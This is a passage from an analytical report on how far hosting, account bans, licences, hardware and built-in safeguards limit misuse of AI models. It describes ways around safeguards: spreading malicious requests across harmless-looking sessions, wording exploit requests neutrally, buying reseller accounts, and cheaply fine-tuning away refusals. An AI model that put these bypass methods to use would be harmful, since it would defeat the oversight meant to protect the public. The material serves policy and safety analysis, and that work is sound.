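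Someone who loses access to a hosted version has to find another host or buy or rent hardware. Running the model privately may cost more per attempt, but it also avoids the host's logs. Finding another host for a popular model is easy, because any company with enough chips can offer the same weights. Refusing service therefore raises c substantially only if most hosts refuse the same customers or models, which no company can bring about alone.

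Licences have an even narrower reach. A developer can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes, and the threat of a lawsuit may restrain a business with assets and a reputation to lose. That threat adds little deterrence for someone planning a fraud, who already risks prison. Licences can also fail to restrain organisations. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

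### Hardware

A model's size limits who can run it privately, and this barrier remains after release without anyone enforcing it. Compression reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows how much memory the weights alone would need with and without strong compression.

| Model | Weights | At two bytes per weight | At half a byte per weight |
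|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, medium version | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Kimi K3 would need 70 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each to hold its weights uncompressed, at two bytes per weight, or 18 if they were compressed to half a byte. Neither figure includes memory for the text the model is working on. Lambert's guess about running Mythos implied a cost of roughly $100 per chip per day, which would put a private copy of Kimi K3 at about $7,000 a day uncompressed or $1,800 compressed. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a profitable criminal group might, particularly since the rent is the same whether it makes one attempt that day or hundreds. The group could also pay less by renting the chips for a few hours at a time.

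Past releases suggest that a given level of ability will not stay expensive to run for long. After the LLaMA leak, users got the largest version running on a single data-centre chip and the medium one on a laptop, according to Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama*. Stanford researchers made a variant, Alpaca, that could run on a phone. In November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) described running a version of Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. That version has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

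Small models remain less capable than the best large ones, so someone with only a laptop can make attempts cheaply but is less likely to succeed at each. For the most demanding misuse, hardware is probably the strongest remaining barrier, because it makes private attempts more expensive however determined the person is. That barrier weakens whenever somebody trains a smaller model to do the same work. A developer can count on it when assessing a release this year, but cannot control how small an equally capable model will be in three years, when the published weights of today's model will still be available.

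### What governments can reach

Public rules mostly apply before release, or to companies. In July 2025 the European Union issued a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that misuse of published models is hard to monitor, so it encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the models. China's 2023 interim measures apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

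In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests of the most capable models' hacking abilities. It also created a pre-release review that OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* calls "nominally voluntary". Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a request from the administration, Wingrove and Metz reported. With these measures and the order against Fable and Mythos, Washington acted most forcefully against hosted models, which are the easiest to recall.

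Open weights drew attention in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models in the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) objected that a ban would do little for safety and would mainly hurt American startups that rely on these models. Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open weights. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), which is highly critical of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. The administration did not impose a ban.

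A narrower rule could bar only federal contractors from using Chinese open models. Contractors would have a strong reason to obey, and the government would avoid relying on models it distrusts. But the rule would do little to stop misuse by people who already have the weights, since they don't need a federal contract and nobody can see what they run on their own chips. To make their attempts more expensive, a government would have to act on something they need from other people, such as rented computing power or laboratory supplies.

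## Whether hosted access limits an attacker's attempts

Anyone who misuses a hosted model needs an account, and the host can close it. How much this limits them depends on q, the chance that the host closes the account after a failed attempt, and on how hard it is to get another one. Companies' published reports on the misuse they catch give some evidence about both.

### Refusals on hosted and downloaded models

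In mid-2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested two models on hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. The models differed far less in ability, with SaferAI putting GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

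GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, partly because of how SaferAI worded them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the model on their own servers and sent it 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a software exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A careful attacker would word requests this way, because security engineers make the same requests.

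Refusals mainly lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They raise q only if the host counts them and acts on them, and SaferAI did not test whether hosts do this. Expert testers have also defeated the safeguards on several hosted models, though hosts can then repair those safeguards.

### What Anthropic's misuse cases show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them.

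| Who misused Claude | What they did first | What the ban achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | It came after the theft of political parties' donor and member records |
| A weapons group in Yemen | Wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | It ended Claude's help, but the group had built simulation software that works without it |
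| A consultant in Mali, probably working with state intelligence | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | It stopped further design work but not the system, which runs on local models |
| A French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles, mostly through about 70 fake news sites | It came before the sites had built a real audience |

None of these people lost access after a single failure. Anthropic reports how long some operations lasted, but not how many attempts failed before it detected them. In a fifth case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks. But Anthropic closed some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about its defences against companies that copy its models.

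These durations can't show the average because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. People it bans on the first day rarely make interesting case studies, and it can't include those it never catches.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure shows that the company closes accounts routinely, but it doesn't measure what share of misuse the company catches. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its policies, including the rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, and one person may lose many accounts.

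The Yemen case shows a benefit of hosting that doesn't depend on the ban. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group went back to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic could therefore learn about a failure that happened offline, and it shared information about the group with public and private partners.

In another case, an Iranian malware developer used free accounts registered to 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the developer broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. A host that judges each session separately may not recognise such work as an attempt, which keeps q low.

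### New accounts, resellers and stolen keys

The best evidence on how easily people replace closed accounts comes from companies that copy models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly doing it to Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they needed false accounts. The table takes its figures from the September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and a letter to US senators described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. An exchange is one request and its answer.

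| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, up to February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28 million | about 1,100 |
| Z.ai, ten days in June | 273 | about 770,000 | about 2,800 |
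| Moonshot, a separate ten-day period | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

Other American companies report similar activity. Google described one attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The last column of the table shows the upper limit on how often Anthropic can have closed these accounts. It can close each account only once, so even if it eventually closed all 24,000 in the first row, it closed at most one per 670 exchanges, a rate of 0.15%. But an attempt at a harmful task may need hundreds of exchanges. If closures came at random at that rate, an attacker would have a 36% chance of losing the account during an attempt of 300 exchanges.

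That isn't a good estimate of q for a hacker or a poisoner, because most requests made for copying look innocent individually, and hosts presumably catch openly harmful requests sooner. The copying campaigns are better evidence about the supply of accounts, since a new account works equally well for either purpose.

Replacement accounts seem to be plentiful. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Many of these accounts are run by resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations, who open them with false identities and stolen cards and sell access to customers the host would turn away. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and made copying harder to detect by mixing requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers.

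On 8 September 2026 the US government made its own accusation in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically to another route when a host blocks one. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the number of accounts it reported also shows that its own controls failed.

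When a host closes a reseller's account, the reseller sends the customer's next request through another one, so q is close to zero for the customer however closely the host monitors use. To change that, the host has to find the reseller's whole network of accounts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

An attacker who buys access from a reseller to avoid the host's attention may get a weaker model, and a stranger may end up with a record of every failed attempt. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Other resellers save conversations and sell them.

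A stolen API key has two advantages for a criminal over a downloaded model. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer, so a thief who has one uses computing at the customer's expense, while a downloaded model needs chips that somebody has to pay for. The thief also acts under the customer's name. The hacktivist in the first table rotated stolen keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. But the owner or the host can cancel a key as soon as either notices the theft.

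### The cost of losing an account

The earlier formula for the average cost of a success, c/p, can include the price of replacing accounts. A person fails (1 − p)/p times on average for each success, and loses an account after a share q of those failures. If a new account costs a, then:

average cost of a success = (c + (1 − p)qa) / p

This example uses p = 0.1 and the earlier estimate of $69 per run for Kimi K3. The account prices in the table are invented, and the results leave out the first account.

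| Price of a new account | q = 0.2 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $699 | $731 |
| $100 | $870 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $2,490 | $8,790 |

If accounts cost $5, a host that goes from catching a fifth of failures (q = 0.2) to nine-tenths raises the attacker's costs by less than 5%. Making each account cost $1,000 while leaving q at 0.2 more than triples them. The copying campaigns suggest that accounts were easy to replace in 2026, at least for organised buyers.

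Identity checks would raise a, though probably by less than hosts hope. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report ran software that opened accounts on currency exchanges and online marketplaces and got through their automated identity checks. The same methods might work against an AI company. An attacker who uses a stolen key avoids the checks, because the real customer has already passed them.

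A host can also raise c. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, and 许 reports that the company also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. If a safeguard blocks nine requests in ten and blocked requests are free, the attacker pays for only one request in ten. Charging for all ten makes each success ten times as expensive, or somewhat less if blocked requests use less computing. These measures don't affect an attacker who uses a stolen key.

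Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new defences cut the data copiers obtain by about 90% to 99%. That hurts a company that needs millions of answers to train a model, but a criminal who needs one working answer could overcome a 90% cut by making ten times as many requests, if the account isn't shut down first.

These defences cost the host money. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who were paying customers, and that its safeguards block a few innocent requests. A host that looks less closely for misuse earns more, at least in the short run. So there is no reason to expect q to be the same at every company, and attackers can choose which company to use.

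According to Anthropic, researchers at Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but its safeguards spoiled the results. They apparently gave up on Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged that those had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards limited their attempts only on Fable.

### Bans when an open model is just as good

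A banned attacker can also switch to a downloaded model, which limits how much a ban can raise their costs. Suppose an attacker succeeds in half of their attempts at a task with a hosted model and a tenth with an open one, and each attempt costs $69 with either. A success then costs an average of $138 with the hosted model and $690 with the open one. A ban therefore adds at most $552 to the average cost of a success, plus the work of setting up the open model. Once an open model also succeeds half the time, a ban adds only the setup work.

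Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that CAISI rated as about equally good at hacking, came out on 16 June. A hacker whom Anthropic banned in March had no open model of equal ability to turn to, but one banned in July could get similar help from GLM-5.2, given the hardware to run it. Bans therefore protect people mainly until an open model catches up, and hosts gain most by enforcing them strictly on their newest models.

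Anthropic's record partly fits this pattern. Apart from one copying campaign, none of the misuse in its September report involved Fable or its Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had less opportunity to use them, because Fable 5 came out only in June and was switched off for 19 days, and Mythos is open only to selected organisations.

There is evidence that attackers are interested in moving from hosted models to their own copies, but it is harder to show that they have done so. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. An analyst at Halcyon, a security company, told Axios that criminals who had been buying stolen keys could now run the model themselves. A security consultant said that much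 of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use these models on a large scale.

The surveillance system in Mali comes closer. Its builder used Claude to design the software and local models to run it, so Anthropic's ban could not disable the finished system. But the builder was already using local models alongside Claude before the ban. A group that wants the best help and the most privacy might well do the same, using a hosted model for the harmless-looking parts of the work and a downloaded one for the rest.

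Neither the forum posts nor the Mali case shows someone losing a hosted account and continuing with a downloaded model. Investigators would struggle to document such a case because the host can no longer monitor a user after closing the account, and a private copy sends no logs to anyone. A lack of known cases would therefore be only weak evidence that banned users give up.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

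Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled. A host can cancel a stolen access key, but someone who steals the weights keeps a copy and can retry failed attempts in private.

A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to rob hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that all of them failed, and that the group stole customers' keys but never got into Anthropic's own systems. The group wanted access to the model rather than its weights, but breaking into a developer's internal systems could be a step towards stealing the weights.

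Stolen weights may do less damage than published ones, because a thief may keep them private. A spy agency that wants an advantage has little reason to share the weights. But people know when a developer publishes a model and can prepare, while a theft may stay secret for months. If the thief posts the weights, the result is the same as publication, but without the testing a developer might have done first.

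In the two-period example, theft has the same effect as the rival who publishes an equivalent model. A 10% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them at the start of the second period lowers the value of the staged release from 11 to 10.4. Hosting is still the better choice on those numbers, but the case for it depends on the developer's security as well as its ability to ban people.

Training a model on answers collected through accounts on a hosted model can have a similar effect to stealing the hosted model's weights. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it then published. According to Anthropic, Z.ai collected answers from another American company's model to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. If these claims are correct, accounts that the hosts failed to close in time contributed to models that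 nobody can recall.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large that contribution was. 许 gives one measurement from Anthropic, which trained models on Claude Opus 4.8's answers. A model trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. This suggests hiding the reasoning weakens a copy but does not prevent one. A copy also has its own weights and may lack abilities that the copier never asked about, so distillation is slower and less complete than theft.

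### What hosts would have to publish

To calculate q, outsiders need to know how many attempts the host missed as well as how many it caught. A host can't count what it missed from its own logs. It could let independent testers open accounts without telling its monitoring staff and make realistic failed attempts at misuse. If the host closed 40 of 200 such accounts after one failure each, q would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. The testers could repeat this for each kind of misuse, since a host may catch requests about poisons much more often than requests about software.

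Hosts would also need to report how many banned users return. Suppose a host closes the account after 90% of failed attempts, but 80% of the people it bans are back within a day. Then only 18% of failed attempts keep someone out for more than a day. Hosts can use payment details, devices and patterns of use to estimate how many people return, though they will miss the most careful ones. The same testers could find the price of an account by trying to buy one from resellers.

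Hosts could report the number of banned accounts by reason, along with the typical number of requests and days between the first misuse and the ban. Publishing exact detection rules would help attackers, but averages published a few months late would reveal very little. A developer that keeps its weights private because it can stop repeat offenders should be able to show how often it stops them.

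## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

A safeguard inside the weights would travel with the file, unlike a host's bans and monitoring. It could make private misuse more expensive, although the developer still could not recall the model. In the earlier formula for the average cost of a success, F + c/p, a safeguard that people must remove first adds to F, the one-off cost of getting a working copy. A lack of knowledge that a task requires lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, until somebody supplies that knowledge to the model.

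### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, some of it about poisons and software flaws. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and to refuse harmful requests. This later training teaches the model when to withhold information, but the information stays in the weights.

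*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around abilities that it rarely alters. Someone who wants a model without safeguards therefore only has to undo the safety fine-tuning, which takes far less training than the model needed to learn chemistry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes more broadly that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

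People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can do it, so a hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes may end up with one that refuses less.

### What removing refusals costs

In research that first appeared in 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Other researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the refusals of one of its closed models, with only ten training examples and for less than $0.20.

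*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the second result as a reason not to restrict open weights, since closed models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness. Fine-tuning does weaken refusals in closed models, but the host keeps the altered model and can inspect the training examples or switch the model off.

Removing safeguards was still cheap in 2026, although the models had become much more capable. According to researchers quoted in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours of work on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. The researchers found that the altered model would give detailed instructions for making weapons and appeared to have kept nearly all its abilities.

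In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how widely this holds. The University of Waterloo's August 2026 announcement about security weaknesses in open models was based on this study. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 variations and picked the one that gave the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They rated answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

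After the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more willing to give harmful answers.

The limit on lost ability matters a great deal because without it, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on the general test, down from 59%. A stripped model that damaged will attempt anything but succeed at little, so its owner avoids refusals but has a much lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Clumsy stripping may therefore protect people a little, but anyone who holds the weights can test the result and start again from the original file.

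These results don't quite show that anyone can make any open-weight model harmful without reducing its ability. Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of up to a tenth of the model's ability, most of their models were small, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. But Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model they tested, and removing its safeguards seems to have reduced its ability very little.

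### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They wanted to keep the filtered models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. To measure this safely, they asked questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

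The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small language model then checked the rest and discarded those that seemed to be about the unwanted topics. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

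The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. They did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, which was over ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

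Running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker had suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be the main obstacle. The biology text and questions in their experiment came from a larger set that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous text would probably be harder to collect.

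That obstacle does not stop an attacker who already has the data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the computing cost only $47 to $79.

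Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A user could find such a passage in a textbook or with a search engine. One of the safeguards added after training made the models worse at using these passages, but it failed when the team combined the passages with hostile fine-tuning.

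O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact, but building a weapon takes many facts and some judgement about how they fit together. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, though to their knowledge nobody had tested this on large ones. If it is true, filtering lowers p even for an attacker with a good library.

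OpenAI had much less success with filtering. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues, who ran the worst-case test of gpt-oss, found the filtering of its training data ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. Casper and colleagues suggest that results depend on such details and that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a narrow topic. OpenAI's larger model may also have learned more from whatever the filter missed.

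Size may not be the problem, though, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing. But gpt-oss-120b is more than sixty times as large as their biggest model, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

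### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small part of its training text. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without specific knowledge.

Skill at hacking doesn't depend on a small set of documents either. A model learns to program from an enormous amount of ordinary code, and much of what it learns also helps it find flaws. To repair a flaw, it has to recognise it and understand how an attacker could use it. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but a good programmer can work out much of their content. Filtering out the code as well would ruin the model for the people most likely to pay for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second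 Key Update*, give coding as an example of an ability that has both high commercial value and potential for misuse.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested how well one programming skill can be separated from related skills. They tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Perl while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. When they changed the whole model, in three of five runs its Bash ability fell further than their limit allowed before they had removed enough Perl. When they added Bash to the skills that the training was supposed to protect, this happened in all five runs.

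Changing only one of the model's 36 layers worked better at first. In all five runs, the model lost about half its ability in Perl without too much damage to its other abilities. But training on eight examples brought back at least half of what it had lost.

Attacking and defending a computer system are presumably harder to separate than Perl and Python, because they draw on the same knowledge of the same software, while the two languages have separate manuals. Proud and Fram altered a finished model. Filtering the training text beforehand might work better, but a developer would first have to decide which text teaches attack and not defence.

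### Training a model to forget or to resist

The Perl experiment is an example of unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. If unlearning worked, a developer could find a dangerous ability in testing and remove it without repeating the pretraining. In tamper-resistant training, which has a related aim, the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to slow a real attacker.

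Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred training steps when outsiders tested them. The defences can also make models less capable for honest users. Of the defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the one that best limited the harm from tampering scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% without the defence.

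Unlearning can also hide knowledge without removing it. Proud and Fram made models worse at completing statements about geography, such as those naming a country's capital. Even after the deepest changes, the models picked the right answer for every fact tested when the question took another form. A developer who checked only one form of question could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Proud and Fram judge that unlearning applied to a finished model can't yet, on its own, support a safety case for open weights, meaning a structured argument that the system's risk is acceptable.

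Starting earlier seems to help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text. At regular intervals during pretraining, they used some of those documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text their largest models, with about 1 billion weights, needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

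| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering out whole documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, and the advantage over filtering alone grew with the size of the model, from threefold in the smallest. (These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. Predicting medical prose as well as another small model is easier to relearn than answering specialist questions.)

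But the cost is still tiny after a twentyfold increase. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens would take one data-centre chip less than a minute. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would cost about four cents. The method could matter more if the advantage kept growing in models a thousand times larger, but Glarou and Jaggi had no means of testing that.

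### One stripped copy serves everyone

Casper and colleagues accept that with enough data and fine-tuning, people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model. They write that developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They also doubt that anyone has achieved this, since even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Removing the safeguards also has to be hard for the first person who does it, because nobody else needs to repeat the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but these users can download one of the thousands of models already online with the safeguards removed.

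If stripping the safeguard from a model costs $50,000, someone who does it alone pays the full amount before making a single attempt. If they sell copies to 1,000 people at cost, each buyer pays $50. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network, each buyer would then spend an average of $690 per success, so the safeguard would raise the cost of a first success by about 7%. If the first person gives the model away, the safeguard adds only the time it takes others to find a copy.

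When someone posts a trick for getting past a hosted model's refusals, by contrast, everyone who copies it must use it on the host's computers and risk a ban. The host can also block the trick for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable.

People can also try to remove a safeguard in private, and try again if they fail. If 100 groups try and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. That chance would be lower if the groups all use the same few techniques, because a defence that stops one group may then stop most of them. But the groups can keep the model file and try again whenever somebody publishes a better technique.

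Attackers may be less likely to find a shared model with dangerous knowledge restored than one with its refusals removed. Many people with no criminal purpose want a model that never refuses, so somebody will usually strip the refusals from a popular model and post the result. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to collect text about biological weapons and train a model on it. A terrorist group or a government that did so might well keep the model to itself, and anyone who posted it would risk attracting the police. Restoring knowledge that a developer left out could therefore remain expensive for each new attacker, even when models without refusals are free to download. This is a better reason to filter training data than the cost of the computing needed to undo the filter, though it applies much less to hacking, where researchers and security companies have good reasons to train and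 share capable models.

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, lists two measures among the most important: curating the training data, and giving auditors full access to the weights so they can test altered versions of the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since tested its model Inkling in a similar way.

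Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which a developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights. The developer can then remove that part from a copy before release, which yields two models from one training run. The developer could publish the model without the dangerous knowledge and host the full model for vetted biologists. Those biologists would lose the privacy of a downloaded copy only when their work needed that knowledge.

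## Where repeated attempts lead to harm and where they do not

A person who has downloaded a model can give it the same request a thousand times without any host noticing. Those requests lead directly to harm for some kinds of misuse, but for others the person has to test the answers in the physical world to find out whether any are right, and can run only a few such tests.

### Three questions about an attempt

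The value of an extra attempt depends on how quickly the attacker learns whether it worked, what consequences a failure has outside the computer, and whether defenders can change the target. Quick feedback lets the attacker keep the successes and learn from the failures. If failures have no consequences outside the computer, the attacker can keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing. Defenders who change the target can lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the attacker is still trying.

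| Misuse | When does the attacker learn whether it worked? | What does a failure cost outside the computer? | Can defenders change the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making sexual abuse imagery | At once, by looking | Nothing | Hardly |
| Building an attack on published software | Within hours or days, by testing it on their own copy | Nothing | Yes, by releasing a fix |
| Breaking into a live network | Often quickly | It may alert the defenders | Yes, even during the attack |
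| Planning an armed attack | Usually during the attack | Arrest, injury or death | Partly, by guarding likely targets |
| Making a chemical weapon | After laboratory work | Materials, time, secrecy and perhaps health | Slowly |
| Making a biological weapon | After laboratory work, and perhaps only after releasing it | Materials, time, secrecy and perhaps health | Slowly |

### Sexual abuse imagery

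An offender who generates sexual images of children needs no materials or accomplices. They can see at once whether an attempt worked. They delete the failures, and every success is itself a harm.

The chance of at least one success understates the harm from retries when an offender uses an image model, because every success adds to the harm. With p = 0.1, fifty attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one image, and further attempts can hardly raise that. But the average number of images, n × p, grows from 5 after fifty attempts to 500 after 5,000. By contrast, a thief who wants one company's files gains little by breaking in twice.

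In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors abuse material worldwide, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). It counted 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times that. Videos increased even faster: the IWF identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026).

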